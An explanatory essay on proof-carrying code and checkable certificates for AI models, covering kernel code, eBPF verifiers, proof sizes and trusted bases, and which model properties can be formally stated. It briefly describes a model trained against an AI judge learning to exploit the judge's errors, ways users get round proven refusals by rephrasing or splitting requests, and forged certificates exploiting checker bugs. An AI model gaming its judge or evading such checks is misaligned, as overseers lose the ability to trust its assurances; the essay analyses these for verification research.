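# Certificates for AI models that third parties can check cheaply

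## Proof-carrying code: the producer proves, the consumer checks

A certificate is data that travels with a program or an AI model and lets someone else check a claim about it without trusting the sender. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built the first working version, for small programs that run inside an operating system, and named the method proof-carrying code. Researchers now ask whether AI developers could ship a model with a similar certificate, one that takes a lot of work to make, takes little to check and is impossible to fake, so that auditors, regulators and buyers need not take the developer's word.

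Suppose a hospital buys a neural network that flags suspicious chest X-rays. The developer sends two files. One holds the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. The other is a certificate for the claim that, for each of ten thousand reference scans, no change in brightness below a fixed size can turn the verdict from "suspicious" to "clear". Someone in the hospital's IT department runs a small program that checks the certificate and returns "accept" or "reject" in a few minutes. Nobody at the hospital has to trust the developer, understand the network or repeat the developer's computation, which may have taken weeks. A regulator who ran the same program on the same files would get the same answer.

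The developer is the producer, the party that makes the model and its certificate. The hospital is the consumer, which checks the certificate before relying on the model. The specification is the exact formal statement that the certificate proves, and the checker is the small program that accepts or rejects the certificate. A checker's most important property is soundness, the guarantee that it does not accept a false claim, or does so only with negligible probability. Rejecting a correct certificate is a much less serious mistake. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a study of checkers written by AI agents, points out that this loses some coverage but no soundness.

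### How the 1996 scheme works

The kernel is the core of an operating system and can access all of the machine's memory. Some applications run much faster if the kernel executes a piece of their code itself, but one bad instruction there can corrupt anything. Necula and Lee proposed that the kernel accept such code only with a proof of its safety attached.

The consumer moves first. The designer of the kernel writes and publishes a safety policy, which is what proof-carrying code calls the specification, in three parts:

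- a condition generator, a procedure that reads machine code and computes a logical formula from it
- a set of axioms and inference rules that proofs may use
- a precondition, which lists what the kernel guarantees at the moment it calls the code

The producer then compiles its program, runs the condition generator on the result, and gets a formula that is true only if the program is safe. It searches for a proof of that formula and packs the code and proof into one file. The consumer takes the code out of the file, runs its own condition generator on it, and checks that the enclosed proof proves the resulting formula. If it does, the kernel can run the code any number of times with no further checks.

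The recomputation is the important step because it ties the proof to this particular code. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a system that uses the same condition generator on both sides, but only the consumer's copy has to be free of bugs. Because the consumer recomputes the conditions, a bug on the producer's side only leads to a file that the consumer rejects. The producer's compiler and theorem prover can therefore be slow, enormous and unreliable without any loss of soundness.

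To show that proving the formula makes a program safe, Necula and Lee define an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one except that it gets stuck before any read or write that the policy forbids. They then prove that if the formula has a proof, and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the imaginary processor never gets stuck. The real processor doesn't check for forbidden reads and writes, but this program never attempts any, so it runs identically on both. An accepted certificate guarantees that the program is safe only if the condition generator, the axioms, the precondition and the checker are all correct. Together, these four components are called the trusted base.

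### Seven instructions, worked through

Necula and Lee's own small example shows how little magic there is in this. A kernel keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry consists of two neighbouring 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry, and the kernel calls that code with the address of the tag in register r0. The code may read both words. It may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may touch nothing else. As a precondition:

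> r0 is a valid 64-bit value, and readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and (if mem[r0] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))

The user's program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. Necula and Lee reordered its loads and reused a register to show that hand optimisation does not harm the proof. The condition generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. It adds a requirement that the address be readable for each load and writable for each store. For arithmetic, it adds no requirement and only substitutes one expression for another. At a branch, it splits the condition into two cases.

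| | Instruction | Effect | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | address of the data word into r1 | readable(r0 + 8), readable(r0 + 8 − 8), and if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | data word into r0 | readable(r0 + 8), readable(r1 − 8), and if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | tag into r2 | readable(r1 − 8), and if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
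| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add 1 to the data | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | jump to the end if the tag is 0 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | writable(r1) |
| 7 | L1: RET | return | nothing |

In the formula to prove, the precondition implies the condition in the top row for every value of r0 and every state of memory. The proof is short. The precondition already contains readable(r0 + 8). For the rest, the prover has to replace r0 + 8 − 8 by r0. Machine arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so this step is valid only if r0 is a proper 64-bit value, which the first clause of the precondition guarantees. After the replacement, readable(r0) and the conditional permission to write both follow directly from the precondition.

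Suppose someone tampers with the file by deleting the branch on line 5. The program then writes to the data word regardless of the tag's value, so the consumer's condition generator produces a formula that requires writable(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The old proof does not prove that formula, and no other proof will, because the formula is false. If they alter the proof instead, the checker rejects it because it either breaks a rule of inference or proves some other formula.

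But if they change line 4 so that it adds 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same, because nothing in the right-hand column depends on the number written. The old proof still applies, so the consumer accepts the file. That is correct by the policy's standard, since the altered program is exactly as safe as the original, though it is not the program the producer wrote. Necula and Lee call their files tamper-proof in the sense that the checker catches any change that could break the policy, but it accepts changes that cannot.

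### What it cost to prove and to check

The file for this example was 340 bytes, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds with a checker written in about five pages of C. For a more realistic test, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters, which inspect every packet arriving from a network and determine whether an application receives it. Under the policy, a filter could read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward. They ran everything on a 175-MHz DEC Alpha workstation, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university.

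| Filter | What it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The theorem prover, which its makers described as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, thousands of times longer than checking the proof took. When the prover got stuck, a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

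The consumer checks the proof once and saves time on every packet afterwards. Necula and Lee calculated how many packets Filter 4 had to process before these savings outweighed the time spent checking, compared with three alternatives. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran, which made it about ten times slower. The certified filter overtook it after 1,200 packets. It took 10,500 packets to overtake a filter written in the type-safe language Modula-3, and 28,000 to overtake one that used software fault isolation, which inserts safety checks into the machine code. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

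These four programs were easy, though, because none had a loop. When Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop) by hand. Their checker handled the result in 3.6 milliseconds, so the difficulty was all on the producer's side. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, but a stuck producer, unlike an ordinary program verifier, can add a run-time check to its own program, which makes the proof easier and the program slightly slower.

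The same arrangement has lately returned to operating systems. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, and a built-in analyser rejects any it cannot show to be safe, including many that are. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records in turn into an 800-byte buffer, with the second limited to the space left by the first. The analyser tracks the second record's starting point and length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates a worst case of 1,600 and rejects the program. Two recent projects allow a proof to settle such cases. For this program, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and relies on the fact that the start and length always add up to 800.

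When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise the checker from one of these projects, they found 13 bugs in it and showed that an attacker could use forged certificates to get unsafe programs accepted. Certificates are impossible to fake only if the checker is correct, and a checker can have bugs like any other software. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof of its soundness.

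### Proofs, signatures, test reports and promises

*Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (Lee, 2004) lists other ways for a host to handle foreign code: trust a signature, supervise the program while it runs, or prove the program safe itself. Supervision adds a lot of overhead, and proving things about other people's programs is extremely hard. With a certificate, the producer, who knows the program best, does the proving, and the host accepts the code because it trusts the logic.

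A digital signature is the option that people most easily mistake for a certificate. It establishes who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the 1997 follow-up, Necula objects that trust in a signature rests on "personal authority", and that trusted people, and the compilers they write, sometimes make errors or even act maliciously. One can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Necula and Lee did expect signatures to be quicker to check and far quicker to produce than proofs. A signature also shows whose program the consumer received, which a proof doesn't, as the program that adds 2 instead of 1 illustrates. A hospital that cares whether it received the developer's actual model, and not merely some model that meets the specification, therefore needs a signature as well.

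A test report records what happened on the inputs that somebody tried. If the X-ray developer tests ten thousand scans at five brightness levels each, the report covers fifty thousand cases, whereas the certificate in the example covers every brightness level in the range. The untested inputs matter because very accurate networks can change their answer when an image changes too little for a person to notice. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) argues from this that networks need explicit specifications. Robustness means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, even for inputs that are in no dataset, so a network cannot learn it from data alone. However, tests can check properties that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether experienced radiologists agree with the model. Proof is stronger evidence where it applies, but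 it applies to far fewer claims than testing does.

*Verifiable training of AI models*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, argues that the EU's AI Act and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act ask for detailed documentation but leave the reader to trust what the provider writes. An advocacy group has reasons to put this starkly, but a document that describes a model does differ from evidence that the reader can check against the model.

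### From kernels to models

The roles carry over to AI fairly easily. The developer is the producer, and an auditor, regulator or buyer is the consumer. The weights and the code that runs them replace the machine code, and a specification of acceptable behaviour replaces the safety policy. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues that only mathematical proof can keep very advanced AI under control, makes proof-carrying code a "fundamental component" of its plan.

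Other work certifies a system's outputs rather than the system itself. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the consumer fixes a policy, an AI agent proposes an action with a certificate, and the consumer checks the certificate without re-running the agent's computation. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for answers. Both certify one output at a time, so neither provides what the hospital was buying.

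AI certificates would also face a problem that proof-carrying code had in the 1990s, which is getting checkers to agree on the rules. Necula admitted that he had picked axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose, and warned that wide use would require all checkers to adopt the same logic. A developer with hundreds of customers is not going to prove the same claim under hundreds of sets of rules. For a kernel, the designer published the policy, but for AI models a standards body or regulator would probably have to do it.

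There are three places where the analogy may break.

Memory safety fits in a few lines, and the kernel can make its own precondition true by calling the code with a valid address. Nobody has written such a policy for a diagnostic model, though something comparable exists for some AI systems. Komendantskaya describes a car whose neural network controls the distance to the car ahead. If the network brakes at least as hard as a fixed constant whenever the gap exceeds the braking distance, the equations of motion guarantee that there is no collision. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists three requirements for a quantitative safety guarantee: a specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. For the car, the world model is a handful of equations. For a diagnostic model, it would have to include scanners, patients and tired doctors, and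 the hospital can't make its assumptions about them true the way the kernel can with its precondition. A badly chosen specification is also the one error that no checker can catch. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* relies on human review to find such errors and acknowledges that a wrong specification can get through.

Neural networks have no readable structure. A condition generator could compute the formula mechanically, because a network is a long series of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, all with exact meanings, but the producer has no reason to give for why the formula should be true. The programmer who wrote the checksum loop could supply its invariant, and a compiler for a type-safe language can emit proofs because, as Lee puts it, it "knows" why each step of the translation preserves meaning. But neural networks, in Komendantskaya's description, are programs that emerge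 from data without direct human guidance on how to do the computation.

Necula and Lee also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially in long runs of conditionals with no loops between them. They guessed that they hadn't met this problem because people find such programs hard to understand and so seldom write them. But training a neural network can produce such a program. A common type of artificial neuron is a conditional that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and a network may contain millions of them.

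The consumer of 1996 also needed the code itself to recompute the formula, but many AI developers won't share their weights with anyone. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor who wants to know how accurately an insurer's model approves and denies claims, on test data the auditor chooses. The insurer refuses to reveal the model for privacy and competitive reasons, so the auditor has no code to run a condition generator on. The main tool cryptographers offer instead is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker of a claim and reveals nothing else about the secret data behind it.

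## Certificate size and how much code must be trusted

The packet filters of 1996 came in files of about a kilobyte or less, and the checker fit in five pages of C. Both sizes depended on how the work was divided between the producer and the checker. A producer can leave out any proof step that the checker can work out on its own, so a bigger checker allows shorter certificates, but the consumer has to trust all of the checker's code.

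Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, measured trusted bases in lines of source code, including the axioms and the specification but not comments or blank lines. They admit that this measure is crude, but it roughly tracks how long a person needs to read and understand the trusted base. They cite an average of one security bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, a trusted base of 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine such bugs, and one of 2,700 lines would contain about one. The rate can't be applied literally to other software, but it explains why people have spent years making checkers smaller.

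### Certificates an eighth the size of the program

A proof written out in full repeats the same formulas many times and can grow exponentially as a result. Necula's first compact encoding of proofs omits whatever the checker can easily reconstruct from context. This reduced certificates to about four times the size of the program, according to *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003).

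His next method went much further by having the checker search for the proof itself. The checker starts from the claim, finds a rule in its list whose conclusion matches, and then tries to prove that rule's premises in the same way. When several rules match, a wrong choice leads to a dead end from which the search must back up. The producer therefore runs the search first and records which choices worked in what is called an oracle. A choice between two rules takes one bit, a choice among four takes two, and a step where only one rule matches takes none. With the oracle, the checker never has to back up. If the bits are wrong, it fails to find a proof and rejects the program.

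Necula found that oracles were about one eighth the size of the machine code in Special J, a proof-carrying system for Java. Wu and colleagues call this figure somewhat misleading because Special J also sends the consumer a Java class file, which lists the types of every method's parameters and results. They argue that this information is really part of the certificate.

The price was a trusted base of about 26,000 lines:

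| Part of the oracle-based system | Lines |
|---|---|
| Condition generator, in C | 23,000 |
| Proof checker, in C | 1,400 |
| Search engine that follows the oracle, in C | 800 |
| Axioms about Java's types | 700 |

The smallest part contained a serious error. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) showed that one of Special J's axioms was false and that the error had gone undetected for more than three years. A Java object starts with a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To run a method of object x, compiled code looks up the method in x's table and calls it on x. The faulty axiom also let code look up the method in x's table and call it on a different object, y. Suppose x's class stores a byte array in its first field and the method writes to that array, while y has an integer in the same position. The method then treats y's integer as an address and writes there,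 so whoever chose the integer controls which part of memory is overwritten.

The C code could have been perfect and the checker would still have accepted this program, because its proof followed the rules.

### Proofs from bare logic

Appel and colleagues removed the condition generator and the axioms about types. They kept ordinary logic, some arithmetic and a description of the Sparc processor, and the producer had to prove everything else from these. They called this foundational proof-carrying code.

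The description says how each instruction changes the registers r and the memory m. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third and leaves everything else alone. A forbidden read or write has no next state at all, which is the same device as the imaginary processor of 1996. The specification then takes two lines:

> safe-state(r, m): every state that the processor can reach from (r, m) has a next state
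>
> safe(p): wherever p is loaded in memory, starting the processor at its first instruction gives a safe state

The trusted base shrank to 2,668 lines, of which 1,865 define the logic, arithmetic, processor and safety, and 803 are program code. More than half of the program code parses the definitions, so that people can read them as text instead of as a graph of 22,270 nodes. The part that checks proofs takes 167 lines. Appel and colleagues also considered that the C compiler could be buggy or malicious. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a determined person to read and compare with the source.

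However, the certificates could be 1,000 times as large as the program, and users would not want to download a gigabyte of proof with a megabyte of software. Checking time was tolerable. A sample proof of general facts about Sparc code had 4.2 million nodes and took about ten seconds to check on a 1 GHz PC.

Adding a little trusted code can sometimes make certificates much smaller. Machine code is full of 32-bit numbers, and deriving even 10 + 2 = 12 from the basic axioms of arithmetic takes many steps. Appel and colleagues added 55 lines to their checker so that it could add, multiply and divide such numbers, which by their account saved millions of lines of axioms.

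Wu, Appel and Stump then found a way to get most of both benefits. The reason Necula's system had to trust its typing rules was that nobody had proved them. In the new scheme the rules come from the producer, with proofs:

1. The consumer loads the axioms and the definition of safety.
2. The producer sends a set of typing rules and a proof, from those axioms, that each rule is sound. The checker checks these proofs once.
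3. For each program, the producer sends the code and a short hint, such as the types of its variables. The checker runs the rules on the hint and the code.

A false rule like the one in Special J would fail at the second step. The large proof, roughly 100,000 lines for the Sparc rules, is sent once per compiler rather than once per program. The code for running the rules added a few hundred lines to the checker (244 according to Wu and colleagues, 366 according to Appel and colleagues), bringing it to about 3,000 lines.

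I would not call the problem solved on this evidence, though.

 

The hints took about 30 symbols per machine instruction, far more than an oracle. Wu and colleagues timed the full Sparc rules only in a commercial Prolog system, where 1,816 instructions took 0.2 seconds. Using that system would add it to the trusted base. Their own small interpreter was slower, taking 62 seconds on a toy program of 10,000 declarations.

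### Certifying algorithms

The same idea works for the answers of ordinary programs. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that makes the answer easy to check.

Suppose a program has to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If this is possible, the evidence is the seating plan, and the checker confirms that each pair who quarrelled is apart. If it isn't, the evidence is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which would put the last guest at the same table as the first, even though they have quarrelled. Either way, the checker is a few lines long, and it doesn't matter how the program found the answer or how many bugs the program has.

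The evidence covers only one guest list, so it does not show that the program will be right about the next one. Most of the interesting claims about AI models concern a whole range of inputs.

A short proof can also be harder to find when the answer is "no" than when it is "yes". With three tables, a seating plan is still a short proof that the guests fit, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short when the guests don't fit. The hospital's certificate in the X-ray example is of the harder kind, because it has to prove that no change in brightness within the limit flips a verdict.

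### Proofs of two petabytes

SAT solvers, which handle such questions on an industrial scale, take a formula built from true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. Any such values they find are the certificate. If none exist, they can output a refutation, which is a long list of statements, each following from earlier ones, that ends in a contradiction.

The widely used DRAT format lists little more than the statements, so the checker has to search the earlier statements, possibly millions of them, for those that justify each new one. In 2017 Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced LRAT, which adds the numbers of the justifying statements to each line. With these hints, the checker can be simple enough for people to prove it correct with a proof assistant and still run it at a useful speed.

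The refutations can be enormous. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, at least one group contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). Their proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. This makes the download about 3,000 times smaller, but anyone checking the proof has to redo much of the solver's work. Heule's 2017 solution of Schur Number Five, another problem about splitting numbers into groups, has a two-petabyte proof, which a formally verified checker accepted.

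A two-petabyte proof can be a sound certificate, but it is impractical to attach to a product. Proofs about neural networks can grow in a similar way as the number of cases increases, while succinct cryptographic proofs stay small by relying on cryptographic assumptions.

### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to the reader

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. As in Appel and colleagues' design, a theorem is a type, a proof is an expression, and checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type. Users rarely write these expressions by hand. They use automated procedures, or increasingly AI, and Lean turns the result into one explicit expression, which a small component called the kernel checks. A bug in the automation can at worst produce an expression that the kernel rejects.

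The kernel may still have bugs, so others have written independent checkers that read the same proofs, including nanoda, in Rust, and Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. To pass all of them, a bogus proof would have to exploit a bug in each. Appel and colleagues used the proof system Twelf alongside their own checker, and every bug they found in Twelf over several years made it reject valid proofs rather than accept invalid ones. That is some reassurance, but they had not deliberately attacked Twelf. An adversary can study a published checker for months and build a proof around one flaw, and a developer with a model to sell has some incentive to try.

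A second checker doesn't catch errors in the specification, which made up about two thirds of Appel and colleagues' trusted base. With Lean, the reader still has to inspect the theorem's statement, including every definition it depends on, and the axioms behind the proof. Lean can list the axioms. Most mathematics uses three standard ones, and an unfinished proof adds another to the list. Checking the definitions is harder. A theorem that a model is "robust" may be correctly proved but worthless if the definition of "robust" allows only changes too small to matter.

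### Linux asks for no proof

Unlike the kernel of 1996, Linux normally requires no certificate for the small programs loaded into it through its eBPF system. Instead, a built-in analyser follows every path through the program and tracks the range of values that each register can hold. The whole analyser must therefore be trusted.

Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) pointed out in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* that bugs in the analyser could let malicious programs through, and that some were already listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had yet comprehensively investigated whether the analyser's safety guarantees hold, partly because it has so many features and changes so much with every release. Researchers have verified parts of it, including the arithmetic on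 ranges.

*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), sent to Linux developers in November 2025, proposes BCF, a design for accepting safe programs that the analyser would otherwise reject. When the analyser gets stuck, it records the exact condition that would let it continue and pauses. A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof of that condition. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust it because a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks the proof.

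In one of Sun's examples, a program takes an unknown 32-bit number, shifts it right by 31 places so that only copies of its sign bit remain, and applies a bitwise AND with −134, which gives either 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the result is −136, which is impossible, but the analyser fails to rule this out and rejects the program because of an error inside the branch. The program has nine instructions, and the proof that the branch is unreachable takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

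With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 safe programs that it had previously rejected. The programs came from a collection of 1,588 files. Many of these were the same source compiled with different settings, and Sun removed those that the analyser processed identically. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

This checker also has a trade-off between proof size and how much code must be trusted. Sun notes that two rules would be enough in theory, one that breaks statements about numbers into statements about single bits and one that combines those. The checker has 50 rules because the others make proofs shorter. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker, 12 of them in those other rules.

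One rule simplified a comparison between two products by cancelling a common factor. This works for ordinary integers but not for machine integers, which wrap around when they overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is −128, so 64 × 2 < 0 × 2 is true, but cancelling the 2 gives 64 < 0, which is false. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any claim.

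Their replacement, Keel, handles the shortcuts much as Wu, Appel and Stump did. It stores 164 rewriting rules as data, each with its own soundness proof in Lean, so adding a rule requires a new proof but no change to the checker's code. The C program runs to about 6,600 lines, more than the one it replaces, but a Lean proof covers it, so the consumer no longer has to trust those lines directly. The consumer must still trust the analyser that writes the conditions, the definitions of machine arithmetic and of C, the assumptions about the rest of the kernel, a 268-line program that prints the C code, the C compiler and Lean itself. Keel was also 1.3 times faster overall. Because a hostile certificate could exhaust the kernel's time or memory, Keel sets a budget proportional to the size of its input and rejects anything that exceeds it.

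Other designs put the boundary elsewhere. Proof-Carrying BPF, the closest to the 1996 scheme, generates proofs at compile time and ships them inside the program file. Wu, Feng and colleagues have programmers annotate their source code, and a small checker then works on the compiled result. Cai and colleagues report that ExoBPF, an earlier attempt at full proof-carrying code for eBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would replace general-purpose proofs with a restricted certificate language designed only for eBPF.

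The table sets these schemes side by side. The figures come from very different machines and tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

| Scheme | Certificate size | Checking cost | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filters, 1996 | 385 to 1,024 bytes, including the code | 0.8 to 2.4 ms | condition generator, axioms, precondition, five-page checker |
| Special J with oracles | 1/8 of the program, plus a class file | one search without backing up | about 26,000 lines |
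| Foundational proofs | up to about 1,000 times the program | about 10 s for 4.2 million nodes | 2,668 lines |
| Foundational proofs with typing rules | about 30 symbols per instruction, after one large proof | 0.2 s for 1,816 instructions in a commercial Prolog | about 3,000 lines, without that Prolog |
| SAT refutation, Schur Number Five | 2 petabytes | a pass over the whole proof | verified checker and its proof assistant, encoding of the problem |
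| eBPF without proofs | none | analysis of every path | the kernel's whole analyser |
| eBPF with BCF | 168 bytes to 8.4 MB | up to about 3 s | analyser and about 5,000 lines of checker |
| eBPF with Keel | same format as BCF | 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of certificates | analyser, definitions, kernel assumptions, code printer, C compiler, Lean |

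## Which properties of a model can be stated and proved

The schemes in the last table all prove claims that fit in a few lines, such as that a program accesses only its own memory or that a formula has no solution. Buyers and regulators of AI models usually want to know whether a model is accurate, fair or dangerous, which is vaguer. Nobody can prove such a claim until someone has written it as a formal condition, and nobody knows how to do that for some of them.

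### Five kinds of claim

For a neural network f, the standard form of a claim is

> for every input x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x))

where P picks out the inputs that the claim covers and Q is the condition on the output. In the X-ray example, P(x) is true if x is a reference scan whose brightness has changed by less than the limit, and Q is true if the verdict has not become "clear". A network verifier is a program that tries to prove such claims. It looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but not Q, or shows that none exists. Most verifiers handle only simple conditions, typically linear bounds on the numbers that go in and come out, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

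Other claims are about averages, about where a model or an answer came from, or about what happens after the model has answered.

| Kind of claim | Example | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Range | no small change in brightness clears a suspicious scan | for every x with P(x), Q(x, f(x)) |
| Average | the verdict is right for 95% of scans | for x drawn from a distribution D, Q(x, f(x)) has probability at least 0.95 |
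| Training | the developer trained the model on these scans and no others | f is the output of training program T on dataset S with random numbers r |
| Identity | this verdict came from the model that the hospital bought | y = f(x), and f is the model that the developer fixed earlier |
| Effect | nobody uses the model's answers to build a weapon | none without a formal description of the world |

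People who know an application well can sometimes write the condition for a range claim. For example, the field's oldest benchmark is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid another. It takes five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine conditions, one of which is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

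Each of those measurements has a physical meaning, so a few bounds can describe a dangerous situation, but a single pixel has no such meaning. Ideally P would pick out every chest X-ray that a hospital might take, but nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a realistic chest X-ray. People usually settle for small regions around known examples, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. A proof about such regions around ten thousand reference scans therefore leaves out nearly every future patient, whose scan will differ from all of them by more than a slight change in brightness.

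Even a well-chosen condition can be ambiguous, so two honest checkers could disagree about whether the same network satisfies it. VNN-LIB, the usual language for range claims, has no formally defined meaning. The documentation of ONNX, the file format used with it, has only one sentence on one of the most common operations in image networks. Verifiers may also treat the weights as exact real numbers, while the hospital's network rounds them.

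A claim about a model's average accuracy is difficult to state and prove because it requires a distribution of inputs and the right answer for each one. No known formula computes from a scan's pixels whether the patient has cancer. An auditor can estimate accuracy from labelled scans, and a proof can bound the average for a small model on an artificial distribution, but neither covers a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without its test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A model that is right for 95% of scans may also miss every case of one rare disease, which the average would not reveal.

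Training and identity claims are easier to state because they only concern whether a known computation ran correctly, so the developer doesn't have to define a realistic scan. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it, and later proves that the training run or the answer matches it. An identity proof would stop a provider from charging for its best model while serving a cheaper one. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, divide a model's life into six stages, from collecting data to removing the influence of particular data points. They find cryptographic tools for most stages, but no complete method for preparing data and no system that links all the stages. These proofs don't show whether the model is any good, because a developer can prove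 that it ran the agreed program on the agreed scans even if half the labels are wrong.

Proving a claim about a model's effects requires a link from the network's output to what happens afterwards. For Komendantskaya's car, the equations of motion supply that link, provided the producer also proves that the network still brakes hard enough after ordinary code rescales its inputs and outputs. Nobody has such equations for "will not help build a weapon". "Does not deceive" has the further difficulty that deception depends on the model's beliefs, which researchers cannot reliably extract from a network.

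### Refusals, judges and fairness

Suppose a regulator asks for proof that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A developer could state this as a range claim about text, namely that for every prompt on a list, the reply belongs to a set of refusals. (Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the claim would also have to fix the random numbers or bound a probability.) The developer might be able to prove this, but the proof would give the regulator little assurance. A user can rephrase a request so that it is no longer on the list, or split it into several harmless-looking questions. A reply can also open with a refusal and then give the dangerous information anyway.

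The regulator ultimately cares about what a reader can do with the reply, which depends on what the reader already knows and owns. The same paragraph about toxins may help a poisoner, a doctor or nobody. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a similar requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and concludes that a robust formal version would need a very detailed model of the world. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm. Using a proxy that is easier to measure is risky, because it may match harm well in ordinary conversations but stop matching it once a system optimises against it.

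One way around this problem is to let a second model judge the replies. The claim "for every prompt in this range, the judge rates the reply harmless" is completely formal, because the judge is a fixed network too. But the judge becomes part of the specification, and therefore of the trusted base. It may have billions of weights that nobody can read, whereas Appel and colleagues reduced their trusted base to 2,668 readable lines. The judge may also be wrong about unusual replies, and a model trained to satisfy it may learn to produce the replies it gets wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything humans might want, in every context). It places plain-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2, one level below hand-written conditions for a few limited properties.

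Fairness, by contrast, has several formal conditions, and they conflict. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people would repay, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so the groups have equal error rates.

| | Would repay | Approved and would repay | Approved and would not repay | Share of approved who repay |
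|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

This model is unfair by another common definition, because approved applicants repay at different rates in each group. Changing the threshold for one group would fix that but make the error rates unequal. If the groups repay at different rates overall, any model that approves some applicants who would repay and some who wouldn't must fail at least one of the two definitions. A certificate could prove that a model meets either definition. The bank would presumably offer a certificate for the one its model satisfies, so someone else has to choose the definition.

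### Rice's theorem leaves room for certificates

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some computable functions have and others lack. This may seem to rule out proofs about AI models, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar intuition, that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

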